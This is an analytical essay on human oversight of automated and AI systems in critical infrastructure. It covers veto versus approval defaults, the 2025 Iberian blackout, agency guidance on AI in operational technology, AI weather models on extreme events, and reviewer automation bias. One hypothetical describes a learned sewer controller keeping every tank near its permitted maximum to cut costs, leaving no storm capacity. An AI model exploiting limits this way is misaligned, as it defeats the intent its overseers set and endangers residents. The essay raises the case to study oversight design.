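Engineers have long ranked automated systems by how much authority the machine has. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published an influential scale of this kind in 2000. As Baum and Laux quote it, a computer at level 5 "executes that suggestion if the human approves", while at level 6 it "allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution". The scale treats the move from level 5 to level 6 as one more step towards automation, but Baum and Laux point out that it also changes the kind of role the human has, from approving an action before it can happen to stopping one that will otherwise go ahead.

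The change matters most when the person is absent or undecided. Suppose software recommends opening a dam's spillway and the operator's connection fails before she can answer. The spillway stays shut at level 5, but at level 6 it opens when the veto period ends. Opening it unnecessarily could flood people downstream, while failing to open it when needed could let water over the top of the dam. Engineers who choose between approval and veto are therefore deciding what happens by default, and the better default depends on which error would be worse. They also have to set the length of the veto period, which could be two seconds or two hours at level 6.

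Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, propose four modes for critical infrastructure. The first is full automation, for tasks such as balancing load on a grid within milliseconds. In the second, a supervisor can override the system, and in the third, the system cannot proceed without approval. In the fourth, "human-in-command", people define the goals, safety limits and thresholds for escalation. Sharma and Pursiainen expect one system to use several modes at once.

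The fourth mode resembles anticipatory control, but Sharma and Pursiainen recommend it mainly for crises and unexpected events, where political and ethical trade-offs arise. Their fully automated mode also operates within constraints and fallbacks that somebody has defined. If people can inspect and revise those constraints, Baum and Laux would say they have a role there too. People can therefore have a good deal of control over a system described as "human out of the loop" by setting its limits in advance.

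### How much time each role needs

Some tasks happen too fast for some of these roles. The blackout that hit Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 provides figures for the fastest tasks, because investigators reconstructed it to the millisecond. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* gives the sequence from the official factual report. The figures below for relays and load shedding are intervals between events that day, and the devices themselves can act faster.

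| Task | Time available | Source of the figure | Human role that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protective relays, which disconnect equipment in danger | About 2 seconds between Iberia starting to lose step with the European grid and the lines to France disconnecting | Modern Power Systems | Limits set in advance |
| Automatic load shedding, which cuts off some customers to save the grid | About 3 seconds, the period in which it operated | Modern Power Systems | Limits set in advance |
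| Grid dispatch, including changes to cross-border flows | About 29 minutes between the first oscillation and the start of the collapse | Modern Power Systems | On the loop, with approval for larger changes |
| Dam releases | Hours or days on many rivers, less in a flash flood | Rough estimate | In the loop, with limits set in advance for emergencies |
| Flood warnings | 13 to 21 hours in Dublin's trials | The Irish Times | In the loop |
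| Grid expansion | Years | Rough estimate | In the loop, with repeated review |

These times are upper limits on how long people have to decide, because carrying out the decision also takes time. If moving residents out of a low-lying district takes eight hours, a 13-hour warning leaves five hours to decide.

A single piece of infrastructure may need all three human roles within a day. Sharma and Pursiainen assign the restoration of service after a failure to the mode that requires human approval. In April 2025, the grid collapsed within seconds, and restoring service took up to 16 hours in parts of Spain.

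### When approval would come too late

The first rows of the table support the objection that human approval can be too slow, because some actions protect people only if they happen before anyone could approve them. A rule requiring a person to approve every high-stakes action would either forbid these actions or delay them until they were useless, harming the people it was meant to protect.

The Iberian blackout is a good test of the objection, though it is evidence about timing rather than AI, which the official investigators did not identify as a cause. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators (the companies that run high-voltage grids), set up a panel of 49 experts under EU rules. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) summarises the findings of the panel, which attributed the blackout to many interacting factors.

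The central problem was voltage. Equipment on an alternating-current grid can supply or absorb reactive power, which does no useful work but affects voltage. Absorbing it lowers the local voltage. Some Spanish generators were absorbing reactive power that day, so when they disconnected, the voltage rose. Protection systems disconnect generators if the voltage gets too high, so each disconnection made the next more likely.

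The grid had oscillated twice in the half hour before, from 12:03 to 12:08 and from 12:19 to 12:22. Operators in Spain and France responded by cutting exports to France, connecting more lines in southern Spain and changing how the direct-current link between the countries operated. The oscillations died down. By 12:32 the voltage on Spain's main 400-kilovolt network was below 420 kilovolts and nothing looked seriously wrong.

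The last phase took less than 90 seconds. According to the briefing for ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), the first major loss came at 12:32:57, when 355 megawatts of generation near Granada disconnected. Another 727 megawatts disconnected in Badajoz at 12:33:16, and 928 megawatts across several provinces by 12:33:18. At 12:33:19 Spain and Portugal began to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe, meaning their generators no longer turned in step with the others. Operators had 22 seconds after the Granada loss and three after the first loss in Badajoz, so someone who needed ten seconds to read and approve a response to Badajoz would have been too late.

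One possible response did depend on people. Staff manually switched Spain's shunt reactors, large coils that hold the voltage down by absorbing reactive power. At 12:32, about 58% of the reactors' capacity was in use. The remaining reactors could have absorbed more, but staff could not connect them in time. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, operators had disconnected some of them minutes earlier, when the oscillations pushed the voltage down.

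The panel recommended that grid operators control these reactors automatically. Its simulations indicated that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, although that does not prove that automatic switching alone would have done so. The recommendation still supports the speed objection. A human step was too slow in an emergency that left more than 50 million people without electricity, and the panel proposed removing it. A principle that required approval each time a reactor switched on would rule out this remedy.

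### Deciding before the emergency

The best reply is that people can make the decision earlier. Before an automatic reactor goes into service, engineers can decide the voltage at which it connects, how much reactive power it may absorb, what it does if a sensor fails, and when control must return to people. They can debate these choices for weeks, test them in simulations and change them later.

This also fits the test for sole reliance. If a learned controller operated the reactor, its output might alone determine a particular switching action at 12:33:17. But the engineers would have decided whether to let it act, and within what limits, using evidence that could have led them to decide otherwise. For actions this fast, the no-sole-delegation principle has to apply to the limits, because nobody can exercise judgement over each action.

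Much of what happened in Iberia followed from choices that people had made long before 12:32. Spanish rules let the 400-kilovolt network run at up to 435 kilovolts, against an upper limit of 420 in most of Europe. They required generators to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on their age. The grid could therefore be within its permitted range at a voltage where some generators were allowed to disconnect. Renewable plants also operated in a mode that tied the reactive power they absorbed to the electricity they produced, so when their output fell, they absorbed less, regardless of the voltage.

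*Reflections From the Iberian Blackout*, from the UK Energy Research Centre, describes the conditions as "challenging but should not have been unexpected or unmanageable" and attributes the failure to the systems and processes meant to manage them. That judgement was made with hindsight, but there were also signs on the day. EPRI, an American electricity research institute, found large and rapid voltage fluctuations throughout the morning and regards them as a precursor of instability. EPRI places some of the voltages in the emergency operating range, while the panel describes them as within the operational range. Spain's unusually wide limits probably explain much of that difference.

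Operators also had hours to make some of their decisions. *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025), a presentation of the factual report, describes a generating unit in Andalusia that became unavailable the evening before. The Spanish operator brought in another unit overnight. After security assessments in the morning, it concluded that it did not need a replacement for the rest of the day. Nobody has shown that one more unit would have prevented the blackout, but people had time to discuss this decision about voltage control, which they did not have during the final cascade that day.

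### What limits set in advance leave uncovered

Limits work only against dangers that somebody anticipated. Spain and Portugal both had automatic load shedding, which was fast enough to act within three seconds and operated as designed. Its designers had built it mainly for a shortage of generation, which makes grid frequency fall. Cutting off customers reduces demand and helps to restore the balance. In April 2025 the frequency fell because high voltage was disconnecting generators, and load shedding did not address that. It may even have added to the problem, since lightly loaded lines tend to run at higher voltages.

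Another gap arises when the people who set the limits don't control the equipment, because a limit has little effect if thousands of devices follow other settings. The panel found that overvoltage protection at some generators was set below the levels the rules required, so those plants disconnected too early. Some disconnected instantly, without the short delay that would have let a brief spike pass. Rooftop solar systems, which grid operators mostly couldn't see or control, also disconnected as the voltage rose.

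A sensible response to one danger can also make another more likely, so having a protocol for each may not be enough. The operators' measures against the oscillations followed an agreed protocol and worked, but they also raised the voltage. *The Iberian Blackout* (2025), a technical analysis of the event, notes that damping oscillations can use up some of the margin against overvoltage.

AI controllers add another difficulty, because a system that learns may find combinations of permitted actions that nobody considered. For example, a sewer controller might be allowed to fill each of twelve storage tanks to 90%, and learn to keep them all at that level in dry weather because this reduces pumping costs. If a storm then arrives, the network has almost no room left, even though every tank is within its limit. A rule requiring a minimum total spare capacity would prevent this, but only if someone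 had thought of it beforehand. Sharma and Pursiainen write that AI systems can behave unpredictably in conditions unlike those in their training data, and those are also the conditions that the people who set the limits are least likely to have foreseen.

Regular review after the fact can close some of these gaps. The panel recommends a routine check whenever a generator disconnects unexpectedly during normal operation, so that engineers find a wrong setting before it contributes to a large failure. This is asynchronous oversight in Baum and Laux's terms, and it gives people the evidence they need to revise their limits. However, it won't reveal a danger that has never caused a small incident.

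### The 2025 guidance on AI in operational technology

In December 2025 nine government agencies from seven countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which gives advice on using machine learning, large language models and AI agents. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre co-authored it in collaboration with agencies that included the FBI and the national cyber security bodies of Germany and the United Kingdom.

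Its firmest statement is that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. The agencies mean physical safety, such as whether a dam or treatment plant could hurt someone. They reason that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently, and that a language model can invent plausible but false information. The second concern also applies when a person makes the final decision, because an operator could act on a false summary of a valve's condition.

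The agencies accept some AI near equipment, noting that some modern controllers already run small predictive models to detect anomalies or balance loads. They say language models typically belong in business systems, where the models may work on data exported from the control network. This distinction is more useful than one between AI and no AI because it depends on what the model does and how far its errors can spread.

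CISA and its partners recommend limiting, rather than prohibiting, AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, "to account for safety concerns and latency limitations". Their worry about latency is that AI systems may be too slow for the strict timing of industrial control, and adding a person would slow the response further. For the fastest tasks, then, the advice makes most sense as a reason to keep AI out and rely on conventional relays.

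The agencies are more specific about AI that changes control logic while equipment is running, where a problem can escalate before operators notice it. They advise using safety thresholds, alternative sensor readings or changes in the system's state to set points at which a person intervenes. A water utility might let software vary a pump's speed between 40% and 80% and require approval for anything outside that range. It might also pause the software when a separate gauge's reading differs from that of the gauge the model uses, and have an operator approve any change from normal to storm operation. The operator would rely on preset limits while the software stayed within them, and would act as a gate at each intervention point. The agencies call all of this "human-in-the-loop", a looser use of the term than Baum and Laux's.

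AI that only makes recommendations needs fewer safeguards. The guidance suggests putting its recommendations through a plant's existing change-management process. In a fictional example, a model predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, which leaves ample time for an engineer to inspect the generator before anyone replaces it.

The guidance also says operators should set performance and safety thresholds below which the plant stops using the AI, and should be able to revert to traditional automation or manual operation. Which of the two is suitable depends on how quickly the system needs a response. Staff can take over a pumping schedule by hand, but manual control is of little use when voltage is rising by the second, as the manual switching of reactors in Spain shows. In such cases the fallback has to be another automatic system.

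Manual operation also depends on people who still know how to do it. The agencies warn that staff may lose these skills if they rely heavily on AI, and recommend training them to check its outputs against other evidence, such as voltage readings, vibration or their own senses. The threshold for abandoning the AI also needs a measure of performance from outside the AI system, because otherwise a fault could disable the safeguard along with the controller.

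The document's advice is voluntary, as are the Iberian panel's recommendations. The agencies encourage operators to sign contracts that require vendors to disclose details of the AI in their equipment and that specify when operators may turn AI features off. Such a contract binds the vendor, but it does not oblige the operator to use those controls.

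## Why a forecast does not settle a decision

An engineer who fixes the water level at which a pump starts has to weigh the cost of pumping against the damage of a flood. From a forecast she can learn how likely the flood is, but not how much the damage matters. The main argument against leaving a high-stakes decision to a forecast rests on this difference:

1. To justify a high-stakes decision, someone needs both the probabilities of the possible outcomes and a weighing of the harms.
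2. A forecast supplies only the probabilities.
3. Those probabilities can be least reliable in the rare conditions that matter most.
4. A forecast alone therefore cannot justify the decision.

Even a perfect forecast would not settle a decision, because people would still have to weigh the harms. Doubts about a forecast's reliability add a separate problem, because people who agree about the harms still need a reason to trust the forecast.

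### The cost-loss rule

Meteorologists have a simple rule for combining probabilities with harms. Let p be the probability of a flood, C the cost of protecting against it, and L the loss that protection would avoid. Acting costs C whether or not the flood comes. Not acting costs L if it comes and nothing if it doesn't, which averages out at p × L. Acting is cheaper on average when C is less than p × L, so the rule is:

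act if p > C/L

Palmer and Richardson, in *Decisions, decisions…!*, an article from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), give the example of a precaution that costs a tenth of the loss it would prevent. Someone facing that choice should act whenever the forecast probability of the damaging event exceeds 10%.

Suppose that evacuating a district costs 2 million and avoids a loss of 40 million. Evacuation is justified if the probability of that loss is above 2/40, or 5%. A forecast of 8% passes this threshold, since staying put would cost 3.2 million on average. If the district includes a hospital and evacuation costs 6 million, the threshold rises to 15%, and the same forecast no longer justifies evacuation. The forecast alone is therefore not enough to tell which decision is right. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* uses this model to explore how the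 benefit of the same forecast varies from one user to another.

Under this rule, a city that evacuates whenever the probability is just above 5% is right each time, even though about 19 in 20 of its evacuations will turn out to be unnecessary. Residents may disagree and stop leaving, in which case C should include the harm a false alarm does to the next warning. The rule also assumes that the city cares only about its average costs over many decisions. A town that could never recover from losing 40 million might reasonably evacuate at 3%. Finally, the rule measures all costs and losses in one unit, so someone has to decide how to count deaths and whether it matters that the people who pay for an evacuation are not always the people it protects.

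A forecast can seem to settle a decision by itself when every plausible set of weights gives the same answer. At a probability of 90%, for example, the city should evacuate at either cost. The decision still depends on the weights, but nobody needs to argue about them.

### When the probability is wrong

Now suppose that the model gives a probability of 4%, but floods follow 10% of such forecasts. Evacuation again costs 2 million, so the threshold is 5% and the council does not evacuate the city. Over 100 such forecasts, the city would lose 400 million in ten floods, whereas evacuating every time would have cost 200 million. The council weighed the harms sensibly but made the wrong choice because the model's probability was too low.

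A city with good records can correct for such an error. CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, notes in its guidance that users would in practice choose their threshold from a forecast's past performance. If the actual risk is reliably 10% when the model's forecast is 4%, and the same ratio holds for lower forecasts, the city should evacuate whenever the forecast exceeds 2%.

Rare events make this hard because they leave little past performance to examine. Suppose that once a year the model gave a 4% chance of a flood. Over 20 years, the city would expect about one flood if the forecasts were right and two if the true rate were 10%. But even at 10%, there is a 39% chance of seeing one flood or none in that time, so the council could wait two decades and still have no good reason to suspect the model.

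### Storms missing from the training data

Most AI weather models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model. Conventional forecasting systems instead use equations of physics to calculate how the atmosphere will change. An AI model might therefore do badly when a storm is stronger than any in its training data.

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* by removing strong storms from the training data. A "gray swan" is a physically possible event that is absent from the record. They trained one version of the AI model FourCastNet on all the ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015 and another without any samples in which air pressure in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals, which roughly excludes cyclones of Category 3 and above. For a third version,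 they removed the same amount of data at random but kept the strong storms, to check whether a smaller training set alone made the forecasts worse. They trained each version five times from different starting points and tested the models on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

The versions trained on strong storms forecast the Category 5 cyclones fairly well, though they tended to underestimate their strength. The version trained without strong storms failed because its cyclones almost stopped intensifying as they approached the lowest pressures in its tropical training data. Their central pressure barely fell below 980 hectopascals, while Category 5 storms in ERA5 are below 970. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, whose winds rose by 85 miles per hour in a day, every forecast from this version showed the storm weakening at first. When Sun and colleagues started the forecasts from storms already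 stronger than any in the training set, the model weakened those too.

The failure would have been hard to spot beforehand. All the versions forecast ordinary global weather about equally well, and the version without strong storms also matched the full version on weaker cyclones and storm tracks. A city that checked only overall accuracy would have had no reason to prefer one version to another. The forecasts of a moderate storm from the version without strong storms also came with no indication that they were unreliable.

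Local gaps in the training data did less harm. FourCastNet retained some skill at forecasting Category 5 storms in the Western Pacific or the North Atlantic when it had trained on strong storms only from outside that region. For three of the 13 Western Pacific storms, it did about as well as the version trained on the full data. Training on strong storms outside the tropics did not help, probably because different physical processes drive them. These results suggest that an AI model can forecast a type of storm that is new to a region if it has trained on similar storms elsewhere. The experiment covers one model and one type of weather, although Sun and colleagues expect the result to apply to other AI models because they learn in much the same way.

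### Record heat, cold and wind

In a broader test, *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. The study divided the world's land, excluding Antarctica, into grid cells and counted a record whenever a cell was hotter, colder or windier than in the same calendar month of any year from 1979 to 2017. It counted 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in 2020. These records are not independent, since one heatwave can break records in many neighbouring cells.

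Across all weather in 2020, most of the AI models forecast temperature better than HRES, and all of them forecast wind better. But for record heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors at nearly all forecast lengths, and its advantage was largest in the first few days. The result was the same for 2018.

The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data. If a model behaves as though 38°C is about the limit, its forecast will be roughly one degree too low on a 39°C day and four degrees too low on a 42°C day. The three AI models also tended to make errors on the same events, possibly because they shared training data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent models would be.

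Zhang and colleagues call for more testing before AI models can be "solely relied upon for high-stakes applications" such as early warning. Sebastian Engelke, one of the paper's authors, said in a press release from KIT (2026), a German university involved in the work, that physics-based models "remain indispensable" for the most extreme events. The call for more testing comes close to the no-sole-delegation principle, but it rests only on the models' current accuracy and would no longer apply if they improved, even though harms would still need to be weighed.

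### Where AI forecasts are better

Part of the AI models' difficulty comes from having to give a single number. Suppose there is a 90% chance that tomorrow will reach 30°C and a 10% chance that it will reach 40°C. Developers often train AI models to minimise the average squared error, and the best single forecast by that measure is the mean, 31°C. If the local record is 38°C, a model trained this way will not forecast a record, despite the 10% chance of one. A single run of a physics-based model simulates one possible version of the day, so it will sometimes show 40°C.

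To apply the cost-loss rule, a city needs the 10% probability rather than the 31°C forecast. Weather services estimate such probabilities by running an ensemble, a set of slightly different forecasts, and counting how many show the event. In an October 2026 preprint, *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues compared two AI ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based one, using 2022 temperatures over land. This time the AI ensembles did better, including on record temperatures.

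Their main measure was the Brier score, which averages the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. For record heat three days ahead, one of the AI models, WeatherNext 2, scored 24% better than the physics-based ensemble. Weather services usually correct their ensembles statistically before using them, and a simple version of that correction improved the ensemble's score by 14%.

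Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than every forecast in the uncorrected physics-based ensemble, depending on how far ahead the forecast was. For WeatherNext 2, the range was 9% to 17%. On record-breaking days, the average of the uncorrected ensemble was typically wrong by 2.8 to 4.1°C, compared with 1.4 to 2.9°C for the AI models and the corrected ensemble.

The physics-based ensemble also gave probabilities that were too low, the kind of error that misled the city with the 4% forecast. Records occurred about one and a half times as often as its probabilities implied, while WeatherNext 2's probabilities were close to correct on average. When Wessel and colleagues checked the forecasts against 5,778 weather stations, the AI models still did better, but by a smaller margin. About half of the station records were hotter than any forecast in the AI ensembles, compared with just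 over 60% for the physics-based ensemble. Their evidence covers one year and one variable, and they do not rule out that AI models have trouble forecasting events outside their training data.

For tropical cyclones, which forecast is better depends on what a city needs to know. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026), another preprint, found that WeatherNext 2 located storms better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble in about 90% of the 41 cases from 2025 that could be scored. But it tended to underestimate the strongest winds, while the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference on average. An emergency manager might therefore prefer the AI forecast for deciding which towns are in danger and the physics-based one for deciding how strong their shelters must be. The tests included only storms that occurred, so they don't show how often either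 system would have raised a false alarm. The paper also cites a separate benchmark in which the American weather service's physics-based ensemble predicted tracks better than the AI ensembles did.

AI models have also shown encouraging results for extreme rain. The review *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) reports that two AI models forecast the heavy rainfall in Dubai in 2024 up to eight days ahead, even though it was about twice the highest value for the region in their training data. As with the cyclones, the models may have learned from similar events in other regions. Hong Kong had four rainstorms of the highest warning level in eight days in 2025. *A historical record of four black rainstorm episodes in Hong Kong, China* (Chan and Kwok, 2025) reports that global AI models skilfully captured two major ones, including in forecasts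 made a week ahead. The four storms differed in how predictable they were.

Combining the two approaches can also help. The review describes a study of the July 2023 North China floods in which researchers ran a regional physics-based model inside a global forecast. Using Pangu-Weather for the global forecast, instead of the American physics-based system, extended useful forecasts of 400 millimetres of rain from three days ahead to eight and a half.

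Weather services already use AI in daily operations. ECMWF put an AI ensemble, AIFS ENS, into operation in 2025, according to a newsletter article that Chalumeau and colleagues cite. Zhang and colleagues recommend running AI and physics-based models in parallel. Disagreement between the two can alert forecasters to a case that needs attention.

### How scoring a forecast involves values

In October 2026, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues returned to the question of why studies of extreme weather reach opposite conclusions. In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, they compared HRES with three AI models on record-breaking weather in 2022, using the same forecasts and records throughout and changing only the scoring method.

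HRES generally did best when the scoring included only cases where a record occurred. That method ignores false alarms, so a model can score well by forecasting records too often. Another method counts false alarms and can penalise them three times as heavily as misses. By that measure, the AI models generally did better than HRES at longer range.

The cost-loss rule shows why the scoring matters. The table's two percentage columns give the rates that Biegert and colleagues found for heat records, pooled over forecasts from one to ten days ahead. The costs are illustrative and assume that a city pays for protection whenever the model forecasts a record and loses 40 million each time the model misses one.

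| Model | Records missed | Record forecasts that were false alarms | Total cost per 100 records if protection costs 2 million | Total cost per 100 records if protection costs 12 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics-based) | 47% | 65% | 2,180 million | 3,701 million |
| GraphCast (AI) | 70% | 50% | 2,917 million | 3,516 million |
| Aurora (AI) | 73% | 29% | 3,002 million | 3,382 million |
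| Pangu-Weather (AI) | 82% | 50% | 3,338 million | 3,704 million |

HRES is the best choice for the city with cheap protection. For the city with expensive protection, Aurora is the best and HRES is almost the worst. Of these two models, HRES is better when protection costs less than about 23% of the loss, and Aurora is better when it costs more. Neither city could choose the right model by asking which is more accurate, because the right model depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm.

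The figures treat each forecast as a yes or no, but a city could also adjust its threshold for acting. Biegert and colleagues found that all the models contained roughly similar information about extremes, and that most of the difference in scores came from how often each model forecast an extreme. An earlier paper, *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026), similarly found that the AI models had greater potential accuracy on records after statistical correction. However, Zhang and colleagues found in their original study that HRES identified records better than the AI models even when they varied the threshold for counting a forecast as a record. The dispute is unresolved, but it is at least partly about which errors matter most.

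The same judgement arises whenever someone accepts evidence as good enough to act on. Evidence rarely makes a claim certain, so whoever accepts the claim risks being wrong, which philosophers of science call inductive risk. How much risk they should tolerate depends on what would happen if they were wrong. Given the same evidence from one inspection, an engineer might accept that a levee is sound if there is only a field behind it, but ask for a second inspection if there is a school.

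Forecasters can avoid some of these judgements by publishing a probability and leaving the rest to others. That is a good reason to prefer a figure of 8% to a bare "flood likely" alert, since somebody chose the alert's cut-off and its recipients may not know what it was. But the developers still had to choose which errors to penalise in training and which record of past weather to treat as the truth. The choice of record can matter a good deal. For 2022, ERA5 contained 622,799 cases of record heat and ECMWF's operational analysis contained 795,818, but Wessel and colleagues found only 317,268 in both. When they scored the models against ERA5, much of AI's advantage disappeared.

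### Sea walls and deep uncertainty

A wrong weather forecast becomes obvious within days, but a city that builds a sea wall may wait 50 years to learn whether it chose the right height. The answer will depend on emissions, ice sheets and how many people have moved in behind the wall. Analysts call uncertainty deep when the people involved don't know, or can't agree on, which model describes the future, what probabilities to use or how to value the outcomes. The cost-loss rule requires a value for p, and under deep uncertainty there may be no single value that everyone has reason to accept.

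A changing climate makes past data a weaker guide to future risk. Suppose engineers want to know whether a severe flood has a 1% or a 2% chance of happening each year, and their records from 1979 to 2017 show no such flood. The chance of seeing none in that period is 68% if the true figure is 1% and 45% if it is 2%, so the records barely help them choose. The difference matters for a wall that has to last 50 years, because the chance of at least one such flood in that time is 39% at the lower figure and 64% at the higher. Older records would normally help, but if the climate has changed, adding them could give the engineers a more precise estimate of the past risk instead of the current one.

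AI can widen the range of futures that planners consider. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) simulated Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, with small changes to the surrounding weather conditions. They used an AI-style method of repeated adjustment to steer the simulated storm towards a chosen outcome. The result turned west like Hurricane Sandy in 2012, with a central pressure more than 20 hectopascals lower. They suggest using such storms in emergency planning and infrastructure design. A simulation like this can show that a storm is plausible, but not whether to expect one every 200 years or every 20,000, so a council still has to decide whether to pay for protection against it.

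Sun and colleagues note that trained AI models run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than the leading numerical models, which lets researchers simulate far more years of weather. More simulations reduce the error that comes from having too few examples, but they don't help if the model cannot produce the worst storms, as happened with the version of FourCastNet trained without strong cyclones.

Planners can sometimes choose well without agreeing on a probability. Suppose that a city is considering three walls, with the following total costs for construction and flood damage over the century:

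| Option | If the sea rises slowly | If the sea rises fast |
|---|---|---|
| Low wall | 30 million | 130 million |
| High wall | 80 million | 80 million |
| Low wall with foundations for raising it later | 40 million | 90 million |

The low wall is cheapest on average if the chance of a fast rise is below 20%, the high wall if it is above 80%, and the extendable wall anywhere in between. Residents who think the chance is 30% and residents who think it is 70% can therefore support the same project. A planning tool that gave a single estimate of 15% would recommend the low wall, and the council would not learn that a modest change in this very uncertain estimate would change the recommendation. The extendable wall, however, depends on a future council noticing the rise in time and finding the money to extend it.

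### Giving the software the weights

One valid objection to this argument is that a city could give a forecasting system estimates of the harms as well as the data. A programmer can add the cost-loss rule in one line, so that the system orders an evacuation whenever the probability passes 5%. If a council has debated that threshold and can change it, people have already weighed the harms, much as engineers do when they set limits for automatic equipment.

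The weights still have to fit the case. A system with a threshold of 5% would order an evacuation at a forecast probability of 8% even if a hospital had opened in the district and raised the cost of evacuating to 6 million. The city could add hospitals to the program, but only after someone realised that they mattered. Fixed weights therefore suit similar, recurring decisions, such as when to start a pump, better than one-off decisions, such as where to build a wall.

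Software can also contain weights that nobody has chosen. Suppose a flood would do 50 million of damage in one district and 10 million in another, with the same number of people in each, because homes in the second are cheaper. A tool that ranks districts by avoided damage gives the first five times the weight. That ranking depends on a judgement about whose losses count, which the council may or may not share and which a member who sees only the ranking can't detect. Chatbots make such judgements harder to detect because they go straight to a recommendation. The ozone limit of 60 parts per billion that ChatGPT suggested to Coglianese implied some balance between health and cost that no official had set. Who should have the authority to set such weights is a question about accountability rather than forecasting.

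### The limits of conventional forecasts

Another objection is that none of this is specific to AI. Physics-based forecasts don't include the value of a home or a life either, and engineers who design walls with conventional statistics rely on the same short records. In the tests on record heat, the probabilities that were too low came from the uncorrected physics-based ensemble. A council that ordered evacuations based solely on HRES would make the same mistake that the no-sole-delegation principle forbids for AI.

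The objection is right that harms must be weighed whatever kind of forecast is used. AI forecasts are now better than others for some purposes, so the principle cannot be defended by claiming that they are worse. A city that ignored a better AI forecast in favour of a less accurate one would put people in danger. The city also cannot assume that its staff would improve the forecast by adjusting it, since that depends on how well people correct forecast errors in practice.

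The remaining difference between AI and physics-based models is mostly in how their errors arise. The equations in a physics-based model still apply to a storm stronger than any on record, even if the model solves them only approximately. An AI model that has learned entirely from past weather may have no comparable basis for predicting such a storm, and Sun and colleagues showed that this weakness can't be detected from the model's accuracy in ordinary weather. Testing can reduce the problem, but outsiders can't always test the models. Zhang told Physics World that big technology companies are developing some of the most recent AI weather models and have not made them publicly available. A weather service can examine its own physics-based model and decades of its forecasts, but a city that buys access to a new AI model may have only the developer's account of how it performs in the storms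 the city most needs to prepare for.

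## Whether human reviewers catch AI errors

A city that can't test a forecasting model may rely on its staff to notice when the model is wrong. One obstacle is automation bias, or undue trust in the software, which can lead to what psychologists call errors of commission and omission. Suppose that software scans camera footage of culverts and flags those that need repair. If it flags a sound culvert and an engineer orders the repair although the footage shows nothing wrong, she makes an error of commission. If it misses a cracked culvert and she never opens the footage, she makes an error of omission. Omissions are harder to avoid because a wrong flag at least draws her attention to the footage.

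People also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice. An engineer who remembers last month's false alarm may reject a repair that a culvert needs. Training her to be more sceptical could reduce one kind of error and increase the other, so a fair test of reviewers has to count both.

*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) cites a 2023 trial by Wang and colleagues in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans with and without AI. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI. This is a share of errors, not of scans, so it doesn't show whether the AI did more harm than good. If the clinicians had made 20 errors per hundred scans without AI and 11 with it, and five of the 11 came from following the AI, the share would be about the same, but patients would still be better off with the AI.

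### When review is worth having

A reviewer improves results if the errors she catches would have cost more than the ones she introduces. Let e be the share of AI outputs that are wrong, d the share of those errors that she catches, and f the share of correct outputs that she wrongly overturns. Let M be the cost of a missed error and W the cost of a wrong override. For each output, review saves e × d × M on average and costs (1 − e) × f × W, so it is worth having if:

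e·d·M > (1 − e)·f·W

Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 5% are wrong, and a reviewer catches 40% of the errors but overturns 3% of the correct outputs. She removes 20 of the 50 errors and wrongly overturns 28 or 29 of the 950 correct outputs, so the number of errors rises from 50 to 58 or 59. The review still reduces total harm if a missed error does more than about 1.4 times as much harm as a wrong override.

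Using the same reviewer is harder to justify when the system is more accurate. If only 1% of the outputs are wrong, she catches four errors and introduces about 30, so her review is worthwhile only if a missed error does more than seven times as much harm (M) as an introduced one (W).

Even where safety is at stake, whether M is much larger than W depends on what the system recommended. Overriding a flood model's correct forecast of a dry night causes a needless evacuation, but overriding its correct forecast of a flood leaves people in bed as the water rises, which is as bad as a flood the model failed to forecast. A city therefore needs separate estimates for warnings and all-clears. The condition also leaves out the reviewer's pay and any delay she causes, and it assumes that she replaces every error she catches with the right answer.

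### Experiments on people working with AI

Many experiments measure the accuracy of people working with AI, which in effect sets M equal to W. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is a medium one.

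People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64, but they did 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). In tasks that required a choice among fixed options, the shortfall was 0.27. Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference.

People and AI together beat either one alone by 0.46 when the people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better.

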